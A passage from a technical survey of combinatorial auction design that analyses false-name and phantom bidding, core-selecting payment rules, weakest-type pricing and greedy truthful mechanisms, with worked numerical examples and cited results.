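Since protection against false names can sacrifice so much value, a seller who cares only about efficiency might keep Vickrey pricing and accept some false names. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014) make this case in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*. They assume that the value a good adds to a bundle grows by at most a factor of $\alpha \geq 1$ as the bundle grows, so a larger $\alpha$ allows stronger complements. Every Nash equilibrium with false names then keeps at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the highest possible value, however many goods the seller offers. The result covers auctions in which only one bidder uses false names, and those in which everyone does but nobody submits bids that could lose money.

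One of their examples contains a phantom bid. A bidder called Dodgers values each of two broadband licences at \$1 billion and the pair at \$8 billion. Its rival Horizon values either licence at \$4 billion and has no use for a second. Horizon loses if it bids under one name. If it uses two names and each bids \$8 billion for a different licence, it wins both, pays \$1 billion for each and makes a profit of \$2 billion. The total value falls from \$8 billion to \$4 billion. Here $\alpha$ is 7, so the guarantee is only one eighth of the maximum value, while the actual result is one half.

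The guarantee is weakest where phantom bids under a second name work best. For a global bidder who values the pair at 1 and each good alone at nothing, no finite $\alpha$ is large enough, so the theorem gives no guarantee. It also assumes an equilibrium, which Gafni and colleagues note might not exist. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta support their case by saying that the efficiency of all known false-name-proof auctions can fall to $1/m$ even when values are additive. That is true of the three older mechanisms they list, but not of MMVIP, which is fully efficient in that case.

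### Cheap identities in other markets

Recent work also studies markets where nobody can check who is behind a name, such as those run on blockchains. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, studies a mechanism in which participants trade bundles of goods without money. Truthful reporting becomes almost optimal as the market grows, provided that every participant's share of the identities shrinks towards zero. A participant who keeps a fixed share can still gain by coordinating its names, even though no single name has any influence. Nag also derives how much each identity would have to cost to make such attacks unprofitable in large markets. The model does not assume free disposal, so its results apply more to cheap names than to bids on unwanted goods.

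*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) covers auctions that reward buyers for inviting others, which gives buyers a reason to invite themselves under new names. It gives a condition on how the auction orders buyers, and when that condition holds, buyers gain nothing from the extra names. A variant that pays buyers more for genuine invitations loses this protection.

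## Payment rules inside the core

Most sellers who reject Vickrey pricing choose payments from the core instead, and lose the guarantee that truthful bidding is best. Economists have proposed several ways of choosing among core payments so that bidders gain less by lying. Most of this work assumes that each bidder bids on one fixed bundle, so it may not apply to phantom bids.

### Why a core auction cannot be truthful

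No auction can always charge core payments and also always make truthful bidding optimal. With the earlier bids of 7 for $A$, 6 for $B$ and 10 for the pair, bidder 1 would still win $A$ by bidding just over 4, and it would then pay no more than that bid. If the auction charged it more than 4 for a bid of 7, bidder 1 would gain by bidding just over 4 instead. A truthful auction can therefore charge bidder 1 at most 4 and, by the same reasoning, bidder 2 at most 3, but the core requires them to pay at least 10 between them.

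Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, prove a more general result. They allow bidders to misreport their values and require only that the equilibrium outcome always be in the core for the bidders' true values. The proof has four steps.

1. Every core outcome is efficient, so such an auction allocates the goods exactly as Vickrey pricing does.
2. Whatever the values, no bidder earns more in the core than under Vickrey pricing.
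3. If the bidders' values are independent, the allocation rule fixes each bidder's expected profit up to a constant. The constant is zero, because a bidder with the lowest possible type has no use for any goods and earns nothing. Expected profits therefore equal those under Vickrey pricing.
4. A profit that is never higher than the Vickrey profit, yet equals it on average, must equal it in practically every case.

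An auction that always reaches the true core is therefore equivalent to Vickrey pricing, and no such auction exists where the Vickrey prices fall outside the core. Allowing or forbidding phantom bids does not change this, since the proof does not restrict how bidders bid.

An auction can choose an outcome in the core for the bids but outside the core for the bidders' true values, even when its equilibrium is efficient. In the earlier equilibrium with a phantom bid, bidder 3 won the pair for 1/2 when only bidder 2 wanted a good, although bidder 2 would have paid up to 4/5.

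Goeree and Lien also compare the VCG-nearest rule with Vickrey pricing in the textbook case, where local values lie between 0 and 1 and the global value lies between 0 and 2. The VCG-nearest rule achieves 98 percent of Vickrey pricing's efficiency and 91 percent of its revenue, and its outcomes are on average 26 percent further from the true core. These figures come from the equilibrium in simple bids, which no longer holds once a local bidder may also bid on the pair.

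Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Envy Quotes and the Iterated Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auction*, accept the impossibility and instead make an assumption about how bidders behave. Their auction runs in rounds, and after each round it quotes every bidder prices for the bundles that bidder is losing. If bidders keep raising their bids whenever a quote looks attractive, and never bid above value, the auction ends very near the core for their true values. The theorem does not show that bidders would want to behave this way.

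### Rules under which a higher bid never lowers the price

Since some incentive to lie must remain, designers can at least try to remove the strangest ones. *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* proposes a minimum standard. A rule is non-decreasing if a bidder who raises any of its offers, without changing who wins what, never pays less as a result. In symbols, if $b_i'(K)\ge b_i(K)$ for every bundle $K$ and the allocation $x$ is optimal under both sets of bids, then

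$$p_i(b_i',b_{-i},x)\ge p_i(b_i,b_{-i},x).$$

First-price and Vickrey pricing both meet the standard, since a winner's payment depends only on its winning offer under first-price and does not depend on its own offers under Vickrey. VCG-nearest pricing fails, as in the earlier example where a losing phantom bid cut a winner's price from 3 to 2.5. It can fail even when every bidder bids on a single bundle. In an example with eleven bidders and six goods, a winner raises its bid from 4 to 5. This lowers another winner's Vickrey price from 2 to 1, which moves the VCG-nearest point and reduces the first winner's payment from about 3.08 to 3.

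The same paper claimed in Proposition 2 that two other core rules are non-decreasing. The proportional rule charges every winner the same fraction of its bid, and the proxy rule charges every winner the same amount, capped at its bid. Both use the smallest fraction or amount that puts the payments in the core. Bosshard, Wang and Seuken have since withdrawn the proposition, crediting Vangelis Markakis and Artem Tsikiridis with helping them find the error.

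*Understanding the Relationship Between Core Constraints and Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (Fritsch, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bidder pays less by raising its bid. Bidder 1 bids 12 for $A$ and 18 for the pair, and bidder 2 bids 9 for $B$. Bidder 1 wins $A$ and bidder 2 wins $B$. Bidder 2 must pay at least $18-12=6$, which is two thirds of its bid, so the proportional rule also charges bidder 1 two thirds of its bid, or 8. If bidder 1 raises its bid for $A$ to 15, bidder 2 needs to pay only 3, a third of its bid, and bidder 1 also pays a third, or 5. Under the proxy rule, the same change cuts bidder 1's payment from 6 to 3.

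The error concerns higher *winning* offers, which loosen the core conditions on other bidders. The proof still holds for losing offers. A higher losing offer can only tighten the core conditions, so it cannot lower the common fraction or amount, or the bidder's own payment. A losing phantom bid therefore never saves its bidder money under these two rules, even though neither rule is non-decreasing.

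### What happens when each bidder has one fixed bundle

Markakis and Tsikiridis, in *On Core-selecting and Core-competitive Mechanisms for Binary Single-Parameter Auctions*, found rules that are non-decreasing and also charge as little as the core allows. In their model, each bidder makes one bid for a bundle that is fixed in advance. Two such rules are the zero-nearest rule, which picks the point of the minimum-revenue core closest to zero payments, and the nearest-bid rule, which picks the point closest to the winning bids.

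When a winner raises its bid, every payment vector in the old core stays in the new one, and any vector added to the core charges this winner more than its old bid. So if the rule now picked a lower payment for the winner, that point was already in the old core. The rule did not pick it then, and the reference point has since either stayed the same or moved towards a higher payment for that winner, so the rule would not pick it now.

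For the same kind of bidder, Fritsch and colleagues prove that the proportional and proxy rules are non-decreasing, and that VCG-nearest is too if no possible allocation has more than three winners. They also show that a bidder gains nothing by overbidding under a non-decreasing core rule. If a truthful bid would win, a higher bid cannot lower the price. If it would lose, the lowest bid that wins is at least the bidder's value, and a core rule never charges less than that.

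All these proofs assume that bidders have no second bundle to bid on, which rules out phantom bids. A small example shows that the assumption is necessary. Let bidder 1 bid 4 for $A$, bidder 2 bid 4 for $B$ and bidder 3 bid 6 for the pair. Any rule that picks from the minimum-revenue core charges bidders 1 and 2 a total of 6. If bidder 2 adds a losing offer of 8 for the pair, bidder 1 has to pay at least $8-4=4$, so bidder 2 pays exactly 2. Under a non-decreasing rule, adding this offer cannot lower bidder 2's payment, so bidder 2 must have paid at most 2 without it. By symmetry, bidder 1 also paid at most 2. Together they then paid at most 4, which contradicts the total of 6. So once bidders may bid on several bundles, no rule that always picks from the minimum-revenue core is non-decreasing.

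The rules still differ in how easily a bidder can exploit them. The table shows what bidder 2 pays for $B$ as it raises its losing offer for the pair.

| Payment rule | No offer for the pair | Offer of 7 | Offer of 7.5 | Offer of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vickrey | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VCG-nearest | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Nearest-bid or zero-nearest | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
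| Proportional or proxy | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Bosshard and Seuken thought that the nearest-bid rule might do better against phantom bids than VCG-nearest, and here it does, slightly. Its reference point is the winning bids, and a losing bid cannot change those the way it changes the Vickrey prices that VCG-nearest uses. Under nearest-bid, the phantom bid becomes profitable only above 7, where it is riskier.

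### Why a non-decreasing rule is not enough

The non-decreasing property compares only bids that lead to the same allocation, so it applies to phantom bids placed to lose but not to those placed to win. The first-price rule is non-decreasing, yet bidder 1 also gained under it by offering 1 for the pair, a bid that won whenever bidder 2 did not take part.

Switching to the nearest-bid rule does not change this gain. As long as neither local bid exceeds the global bid, nearest-bid charges the two local bidders the same as VCG-nearest, so bidder 1 would still earn 0.35 with its best simple bid and 0.45 with the phantom bid. In this example, the proportional and proxy rules also charge the same when each local bidder bids 1/2, so the phantom bid earns 0.45 under those rules too.

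### Payments that ignore small changes in the bid

Day and Milgrom recommended the minimum-revenue core because it keeps the total of bidders' largest possible gains from lying small. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, doubt that bidders can find those largest gains, since a bidder would have to lower its bid almost to the point of losing. Lowering a bid slightly is much easier, and the halfway formula for VCG-nearest makes it profitable at almost no risk.

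They propose reference rules to remove this temptation. The auctioneer sets a reference payment for each winner, which may depend on the losers' bids but not the winners', and then charges the point in the minimum-revenue core closest to those payments. With bids of 7, 6 and 10 and a reference payment of 5 for each local bidder, both pay 5. Bidder 1 would still have paid 5 if it had bid 6.5. But if bidder 2 had bid 4.5, it would have paid 4.5 and bidder 1 would have paid 5.5. A bidder whose bid is below its reference payment therefore gains the full amount of any further shading. The marginal incentive to shade, summed over both winners, is 0 or 1 under this rule and always 1 under VCG-nearest.

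Erdil and Klemperer add that equal reference payments for similar licences are easy to defend as fair. But in a special case they analyse, where everyone knows the global bid and the local values are uniformly distributed, the best equilibrium under VCG-nearest captures 84 percent of the available surplus, while the simplest equilibrium under an equal reference rule captures 75 percent. VCG-nearest has many other equilibria that do much worse, though.

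Abhishek and Hajek (2012), in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, show that for every core-selecting rule and every number of winners $w\ge2$, there is a market in which some winner's price rises at least $1-1/w$ times as fast as its bid. With ten winners, that is at least 90 percent of the incentive to shade bids in a first-price auction. This is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about a typical auction.

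None of this work considers phantom bids, because each bidder in these models makes one bid. The running example suggests that reference rules can help against them, though not reliably. If the reference payment is 1/2 for each local bidder and bidder 2 bids 1/2 whenever it wants $B$, bidder 1 can bid its true value of 6/5 for $A$. It then pays 1/2 when bidder 2 is present and 1 when bidder 2 is absent, for an average profit of 0.45. The phantom bid earned the same profit, so bidder 1 no longer needs it.

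Against such a high bid, however, bidder 2 can again offer almost nothing and leave bidder 1 to pay the full price. The phantom bid prevented this. The reference rule also does not help if bidder 2 bids its true value of 4/5. Bidder 1's best simple bid is then 1/5 for $A$, which wins half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while $(A,\tfrac15)\oplus(AB,1)$ earns 0.6.

### Using what the auctioneer already knows

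The argument that limited bidder 1's price to 4 assumed that, as far as the auctioneer knew, $A$ might have been worth only 4 to bidder 1. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, ask what changes when the auctioneer knows more. For example, a regulator might know that a licence is worth at least a certain amount to an operator.

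Let $\Theta_i$ be the set of valuations that the auctioneer considers possible for bidder $i$, given the others' bids. The weakest type is the valuation in $\Theta_i$ that would add least to the auction. Write $w(\tilde v_i)$ for the highest total that the auctioneer could reach if bidder $i$ reported $\tilde v_i$ and everyone else's bids stayed the same. The weakest-type price is

$$p_i^{WT}=\min_{\tilde v_i\in\Theta_i}w(\tilde v_i)-\sum_{j\ne i}b_j(x_j).$$

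If the auctioneer knows nothing about the bidder's values, the weakest type bids zero on everything and the formula gives the Vickrey price. If it knows the value exactly, the winner pays that value. With partial knowledge, truthful bidding is still optimal because, as under Vickrey pricing, bidder $i$'s own bid affects only which bundle it wins.

Suppose bidder 1 bids 7 for $A$, bidder 2 bids 6 for $B$, and bidder 3 bids 10 for both. The auctioneer knows that $A$ is worth at least 5.5 to bidder 1 and $B$ at least 4.5 to bidder 2. If bidder 1 had bid only 5.5, the highest total value would be $5.5+6=11.5$. Bidder 1 pays this total minus bidder 2's bid, or $11.5-6=5.5$. By the same calculation, bidder 2 pays 4.5. The payments total 10 and lie in the core, and neither bidder could have paid less by lying. If the auctioneer knew only that $A$ was worth at least 6 to bidder 1, and had no lower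 bound for bidder 2, the prices would be 6 and 3, which total one less than the core requires.

Prasad and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible valuations is closed and convex, a truthful core-selecting auction exists if and only if the weakest-type prices are in the core. When one exists, there are often infinitely many, because the seller can lower some of the prices without leaving the core. Their condition replaces the Vickrey prices in the impossibility theorem with higher prices that depend on what the auctioneer knows.

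When the weakest-type prices fall outside the core, Prasad and colleagues charge the smallest core payments that are no lower than those prices. They show that this minimises the winners' total possible gain from lying. In their example, with three goods and ten bidders, each winner's Vickrey price is 10. Knowledge about two of the winners raises the weakest-type prices to 10, 17 and 15. The VCG-nearest payments are 14, 14 and 13, so the winners could gain up to 11 in total by lying. The new rule charges 11, 17 and 15, which cuts the possible gain to 1 and raises the seller's revenue from 41 to 43.

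The simulated auctions used to test the rules had 64 or 128 goods and 250 to 1,000 bids, and the auctioneer had between 1 and 16 facts about each bidder.

- More facts lowered the possible gains from lying steadily, and to well below those under the usual minimum-revenue rules. With 16 facts per bidder, the new rules also closed almost half the gap between minimum-revenue payments and the total value of the allocation.
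- Weakest-type prices rarely reached the core on their own. They did so where Vickrey prices did not in 2.0 percent of auctions with one fact per bidder and 4.2 percent with 16.
- In 7.5 percent of auctions the Vickrey prices were zero and already in the core, so every minimum-revenue rule collected nothing. Weakest-type prices still raised revenue there.

The facts in the test were generated from the bidders' actual bids, so they were always true. A regulator's information would be patchier. Prasad and colleagues also measure the gain of a bidder who knows its rivals' bids. Such a bidder needs only one offer, so this measure cannot capture the gains that make conditional phantom bids worthwhile.

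### Could such knowledge rule out feigned interests?

Prasad and colleagues do not discuss bids on unwanted goods, but we can infer from their definitions that a bidder who is sure the weakest-type prices will lie in the core cannot gain from any lie, including a phantom bid. A bidder who thinks the prices may fall outside the core has no such guarantee, and the simulations suggest that prices usually do fall outside it.

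The conditions that make phantom bids attractive also tend to make the auctioneer's knowledge of bidders' possible values useless. Bosshard and Seuken proved that simple bids cannot be an equilibrium in certain three-bidder auctions with independent local values and a global bid of 1. Suppose the auctioneer knows the range of each value in these auctions. Bidder 2's value can be close to zero, which is why bidder 1 wants a second offer in reserve. But this also means that bidder 2's weakest-type price is only its Vickrey price, which is zero whenever bidder 1's value is above 1. Bidder 1's lowest possible value, $\ell$, is below 1 in all these auctions, and its weakest-type price is the larger of $\ell$ and $1-v_2$. So whenever $v_1>1$ and $v_2>0$, the two prices total less than the global bid of 1 and are outside the core. No truthful core-selecting auction therefore exists for any of these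 settings.

Every fact in the simulations was a lower limit on some combination of a bidder's values. Lower limits raise prices, but they cannot rule out an inflated offer for an unwanted bundle. To exclude phantom bids directly, the auctioneer would need an upper limit. If it knew that $B$ adds nothing to $A$ for bidder 1, for example, it could disregard any premium that bidder 1 offers for the pair. But that fact would leave bidder 1's weakest type at zero, so bidder 1 would still have a reason to shade its bid for $A$. The auctioneer would also have to know in advance which goods each bidder wants, and a mistake would stop an honest bidder from bidding on something it can use. Prasad and colleagues leave open how to design such auctions when the auctioneer's information may be wrong.

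## Allocation rules that are truthful about the wanted bundle

An auctioneer who cannot find out in advance which goods a bidder wants must ask, and needs rules under which the bidder gains nothing by naming extra goods. Vickrey pricing does this for a bidder who uses only one name, but only if the auctioneer solves the winner determination problem exactly. While looking for rules that also run quickly, computer scientists found that getting bidders to be honest about which goods they want is a separate requirement from getting them to be honest about how much they would pay, and is usually harder to meet.

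*Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions* (Mu'alem and Nisan, 2002) deals mostly with single-minded bidders. It calls such a bidder known if the auctioneer can check which bundle the bidder wants. In a computer network, for example, the route of a message reveals which links the sender needs. Later papers call the other single-minded bidders unknown. A known bidder can lie only about how much the bundle is worth to it, while an unknown bidder can also make phantom bids.

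### Honest about the amount, dishonest about the goods

A mechanism, meaning an allocation rule together with a payment rule, is truthful if a bidder does at least as well by bidding honestly as by lying, whatever the other bidders do. Mu'alem and Nisan show that, for known bidders, a mechanism in which losers pay nothing is truthful exactly when a winner who raises its bid still wins and each winner pays its critical value, the lowest bid that would have won. This works because a bidder cannot change its own price, as under Vickrey pricing, where the critical value is the winning threshold.

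A rule that passes this test can still reward phantom bids from unknown bidders. Suppose the auctioneer multiplies each bid by the number of goods in the bundle, accepts the bid with the highest score, and charges the winner its critical value. Bidder 1 wants only $A$, which is worth 6 to it, and a rival bids 5 for $A$ and $B$ together. If bidder 1 bids honestly, it scores 6 against the rival's 10 and loses. If it instead bids 6 for both goods, it scores 12, wins, and pays 5. It leaves $B$ unused and makes a profit of 1.

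Under this rule, bidder 1 pays 10 for $A$ alone but only 5 for $A$ and $B$ together. Changing the payments can't fix this, because the critical value is the only payment that gives bidders no reason to misstate the amount they would pay. The auctioneer has to change how it picks winners.

### The greedy mechanism

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proposes a mechanism that gives single-minded bidders no incentive to misreport either the goods they want or the amount they would pay. Each bidder names one bundle $S$ and one amount $a$. The auctioneer then does the following:

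1. It gives each bid the score $a/\sqrt{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of goods in the bundle, and sorts the bids from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list and accepts every bid that does not overlap with a bid it has already accepted.
3. For each winner, it looks for the first bid further down that lost only because of that winner. If that bid has the score $r$, the winner pays $r\sqrt{|S|}$. If there is no such bid, the winner pays nothing.

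The payment in the third step is the critical value, because a winner with a score below $r$ would have been ranked after the other bid and lost to it.

Lehmann and colleagues prove that any mechanism is truthful for single-minded bidders if it meets four conditions:

- Exactness: a bidder gets exactly the bundle it named, or nothing.
- Monotonicity: a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more money or asks for only some of the same goods.
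- Critical payment: a winner pays the critical value of the bundle it named.
- Participation: a loser pays nothing.

The greedy mechanism clearly meets the first and the last two conditions. It is also monotone. Offering more money or asking for fewer goods can only raise a winning bid's score, so the bid never moves down the list. Any bids still above it were there before, in the same order, so the auctioneer accepts the same ones among them. None of those overlapped with the original bundle, so none overlaps with a smaller one, and the bid still wins.

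Suppose, then, that a bidder wants $S$, values it at $v$, and considers naming some other bundle $T$.

1. If the lie loses, the bidder earns nothing. An honest bidder never earns less than that, because it wins only when $v$ is at least the critical value. So only winning lies matter.
2. If $T$ leaves out a good in $S$, exactness means that the bidder gets $T$ and nothing more. Without the missing good, $T$ is worth nothing to it, and it may have to pay.
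3. If $T$ contains $S$ and some extra goods, monotonicity means that every amount that wins $T$ also wins $S$. The critical value of $S$ is therefore no higher than that of $T$. Both bundles are worth $v$ to the bidder, so it does at least as well by naming $S$.
4. Once the bidder names $S$, only the amount is left to lie about, and the critical value does not depend on it.

Exactness matters in Step 2 because, if the auctioneer gave away unsold goods, a bidder might name only the cheap part of its bundle and hope to receive the rest. Step 3 rules out phantom bids, and the rule that multiplied bids by bundle size failed at that step.

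The proof makes no assumption about the other bidders, so a single-minded bidder can safely bid honestly even if its rivals want several bundles and bid strategically.

### A bidder who wants two goods

Suppose the seller offers $A$, $B$ and $C$. Bidder 1 values $A$ and $B$ together at 12 and has no use for either alone, and its only rival bids 8 for $A$. Bidder 1's honest bid has a score of $12/\sqrt2\approx8.49$, which beats the rival's score of 8, so bidder 1 wins and pays $8\sqrt2\approx11.31$. The table compares this outcome with what bidder 1 would get by lying.

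| Bidder 1 names | Critical value | Worth to bidder 1 | Profit if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 11.31 | 12 | 0.69 |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 13.86 | 12 | −1.86 |
| $A$ only | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding $C$ raises the bundle's price, and a bid of 12 on all three goods would lose with a score of 6.93. Dropping $B$ lowers the price to 8 but leaves bidder 1 with a good it cannot use alone.

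However, this protection raises the price bidder 1 pays for the pair, which would be 8 under Vickrey pricing. If bidder 1 valued the pair at 11 instead of 12, its score would be 7.78 and it would lose. The rival would get $A$, nobody would get $B$, and the total value would be 8 instead of 11.

### Why the square root

Dividing each bid by the square root of the number of goods it covers limits the loss from favoring bundles that are too large or too small. Suppose there are 100 goods. If the auctioneer ranked bids by amount alone, a bid of 1.01 for all the goods would beat 100 bids of 1 for single goods. If it ranked them by amount per good, a bid of 1.01 for one good would beat a bid of 100 for all of them. Either way, the auction could deliver about one hundredth of the available value. With the square root, a bid for all the goods must exceed 10 to beat the single-good bids of 1, and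 the auction delivers at least about a tenth of the available value in both cases.

In general, with $m$ goods, the accepted bids total at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the highest possible total. The proof assigns every bid in the best allocation to an accepted bid that blocked it, meaning one that shares a good with it and has at least as high a score. (A bid that appears in both allocations counts as blocking itself.) Let accepted bid $j$ have the amount $a_j$, the score $r_j$ and $w_j$ goods, and let $O_j$ be the bids it blocked. Then

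$$\sum_{i\in O_j}a_i\;\le\;r_j\sum_{i\in O_j}\sqrt{w_i}\;\le\;r_j\sqrt{w_j}\,\sqrt m\;=\;a_j\sqrt m.$$

The second step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The bids in $O_j$ do not overlap, so at most $w_j$ of them can share a good with bid $j$, and together they contain at most $m$ goods. Summing over all accepted bids gives the result.

The guarantee is only 10 percent for 100 goods, but fast algorithms probably cannot guarantee much more. Lehmann and colleagues show that if an algorithm running in time polynomial in the numbers of goods and bidders had a guarantee noticeably better than $1/\sqrt m$, two classes of computational problems, NP and ZPP, would be equal, which most theorists doubt. This holds even if every bidder is single-minded and honest. In experiments they cite, the greedy method did far better than its guarantee on the bids that the experimenters generated.

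Combining the greedy allocation with Vickrey prices can make an honest bidder lose money. Suppose three bidders bid 10 for $A$, 8 for $B$ and 19 for the pair, and the auctioneer ranks the bids by amount per good. The greedy method accepts the two separate bids. Without the first bidder, it would have accepted the bid of 19, so the Vickrey formula charges the first bidder $19-8=11$ for a good on which it bid 10. If that bid was honest, the bidder would have done better to bid low enough to lose.

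This argument for the greedy method does not apply to auctions small enough to solve exactly, because Vickrey pricing gives them the same protection against phantom bids and allocates the goods better.

### What the greedy mechanism costs the seller

The next table gives the winners' total value for the goods, followed by the seller's revenue. The first row is the familiar three-bidder example. The bids in the other rows are ones Lehmann and colleagues use to compare their mechanism's payments with Vickrey's.

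| Bids for $A$, for $B$ and for the pair | Vickrey pricing | Greedy, ranked by amount per good | Greedy, ranked with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6 and 10 | 13, revenue 7 | 13, revenue 0 | 10, revenue 9.90 |
| 9, 1 and 20 | 20, revenue 10 | 20, revenue 18 | 20, revenue 12.73 |
| 20, 18 and 37 | 38, revenue 36 | 38, revenue 18.50 | 37, revenue 28.28 |
| 10, none and 19 | 19, revenue 10 | 10, revenue 9.50 | 19, revenue 14.14 |

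Neither greedy ranking consistently raises more or less than Vickrey pricing, and revenue does not closely track efficiency. In the first row, the square-root ranking narrowly gives the pair to bidder 3 (a score of 7.07 against 7), which loses 3 in total value but raises 2.90 more than Vickrey pricing. Like Vickrey pricing, the greedy mechanism gives both goods away for free when the bids are 1 for $A$, 1 for $B$ and 1 for the pair.

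The rule is also vulnerable to false names. In the earlier case, the bidder who values $A$ and $B$ at 12 paid 11.31 for them under one name. If it instead bid 12 for $A$ under one name and any small amount for $B$ under another, it would pay 8 for $A$ and nothing for $B$, and earn 4 instead of 0.69.

Payments at the critical value are as important as the ranking. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) analyses the square-root ranking with winners who pay their own bids. It shows that the $1/\sqrt m$ guarantee carries over to a measure it calls competitive efficiency. Each bidder in that analysis has one bundle and one bid. If bidders may submit XOR bids, phantom bids become useful again, as a variant of the example with conditional offers shows. Bidder 3 bids 1 for the pair, bidder 2 bids 0.75 for $B$ half the time, and $A$ is worth 1.2 to bidder 1. A tiny bid for $A$ wins only when bidder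 2 is present, because bidder 2 then outranks bidder 3, and it earns about 0.6. A bid just above 0.71 for $A$ always wins and earns about 0.49. The bid

$$(A,0.01)\oplus(AB,1.01)$$

wins $A$ almost for free when bidder 2 is present and the pair for 1.01 when it is absent, and earns 0.69 on average. If winners pay critical values, bidder 1 earns about 0.85 by offering its true value for $A$ and nothing else.

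### Known bundles allow better rules

When the auctioneer knows which bundle each bidder wants, monotonicity in the amount is enough, so the auctioneer can choose from many more rules. Mu'alem and Nisan build several. For any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, one of them runs in polynomial time and improves the greedy guarantee from $1/\sqrt m$ to $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$. It finds one allocation by trying every combination of a few bids and another with a greedy method that favors small bundles, then keeps the one with the higher total.

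Running two allocation methods and keeping the better result can give unknown bidders a reason to make phantom bids, even if neither method would do so alone. Mu'alem and Nisan show this with two greedy methods, one that ranks bids by amount and one that ranks them by amount per good. In their example, there are five goods. Bidder 1 bids 6 for $A$, bidder 2 bids 5 for $BC$, bidder 3 bids 7 for $CDE$ and bidder 4 bids 12 for all five.

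- With honest bids, ranking by amount accepts bidder 4, for a total of 12. Ranking by amount per good accepts bidders 1 and 2, for a total of 11. The auctioneer keeps the first allocation and bidder 1 loses.
- If bidder 1 bids 6 for $AB$ instead, it still comes first in the ranking by amount per good, but it now blocks bidder 2. That frees $C$, so bidder 3 can win $CDE$. The total is 13, and bidder 1 wins.

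Bidder 1 earns 1 after paying 5, since bidder 2 would have come first against any lower bid. To win $A$ alone, bidder 1 would have had to bid at least 7. Mu'alem and Nisan print bidder 1's second bid as 2, which would lose, but any bid above 5 wins. Bidding on the unwanted good helps bidder 1 by removing a rival whose bid blocked a better partner.

It is still common to assume that bundles are known, partly because this removes such problems. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (2025) extends the greedy method to auctions in which bidders can invite their contacts. It treats the wanted bundles as public, so bidders can lie only about amounts and invitations. *Local Computation Mechanism Design* (Hassidim, Mansour and Vardi, 2013) considers both this case and the reverse, in which everyone knows the amounts and only the wanted goods are secret. Each buyer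 needs just one good from a short, randomly drawn list, and in both cases a randomised truthful mechanism achieves half of the highest possible value.

### Bidders with more than one wanted bundle

Lehmann and colleagues defend their focus on single-minded bidders with a report by the economist Robert Wilson on sales of timber rights in New Zealand, where bidders typically wanted all the locations in one area. Many bidders elsewhere would accept either of two bundles, though, and the greedy mechanism is not truthful for them. Suppose bids are ranked by amount per good and a rival bids 12 for $A$. A bidder who values $A$ at 10, $B$ at 10 and the pair at 30 wins the pair by bidding truthfully, pays 24 and earns 6. If it lowers its bid for the pair to 23, it wins only $B$, pays nothing and earns 10.

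No other payment rule can solve this. Suppose the rival bids 10 for $A$, and bidder 1 wants either $B$ or the pair. If bids are ranked by amount per good and bidder 1 bids less than 10 for $B$, it gets the pair when it bids more than 20 for the pair, and gets $B$ otherwise. In a truthful mechanism, the prices $p_{AB}$ and $p_B$ cannot depend on bidder 1's own bids.

- If the pair is worth just over 20 to it and $B$ just under 10, it must prefer the pair, so $p_{AB}-p_B$ can be at most 10.
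- If the pair is worth just under 20 and $B$ is worth nothing, it must prefer to get $B$, so $p_{AB}-p_B$ must be at least 20.

The greedy method uses only the amount for the pair, but an honest bidder cares about the difference between the two values. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that a bidder who wants $A$ and faces a rival for $ABC$ may place a phantom bid on $C$, overbidding and taking it at a loss to keep the rival from getting all three.

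*Mechanism Design for Single-Value Domains* (Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, 2005) studies an intermediate kind of bidder, who wants any one of several bundles and values them all equally. If the auctioneer knows the bundles, a version of the greedy mechanism is truthful and guarantees $1/(\sqrt m+1)$ of the highest possible total value. If the auctioneer has to ask bidders for their bundles, the mechanism is no longer truthful, as the following example shows. Five computers, P, Q, R, S and T, stand in a ring, and the five links between neighbors are for sale. Bidder 1 would pay 10 to connect P with Q, bidder 2 would pay 5 to connect P with T, and bidder 3 would pay 100 to connect P with Q. Each bidder accepts any unbroken route between its two computers.

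If bidder 3 bids honestly, it wins the link between P and Q and pays 10. If it instead claims to want to connect T with Q, the auctioneer gives it the shortest route, which runs through P and includes that link. The price is now zero, because even a tiny bid would have won bidder 3 the route from T to Q through S and R, which nobody else wants. Bidder 3 therefore saves 10 by claiming an interest in the route through S and R, which is worthless to it and which it never receives.

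Babaioff and colleagues work out what truthfulness requires in such cases. A false claim that wins a useful bundle must never cost less than the honest claim. If a bidder could get what it wants by making a false claim and losing, the honest claim must cost nothing. For single-minded bidders and an exact mechanism, these requirements reduce to the rule that a larger bundle never costs less than a smaller one.

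Recent work suggests that much of the difficulty is unavoidable for bidders with unrestricted values. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, studies deterministic mechanisms in which honesty is a bidder's best strategy whatever the others do, even if they adapt their later messages to the bidder's earlier ones. If bidders exchange only a polynomial number of bits, such a mechanism can guarantee at most a fraction of order $(\log m)/m$ of the highest possible total value, and an existing mechanism achieves this. If bidders were honest without any incentive, the fraction would be of order $1/\sqrt m$, as with the greedy method.

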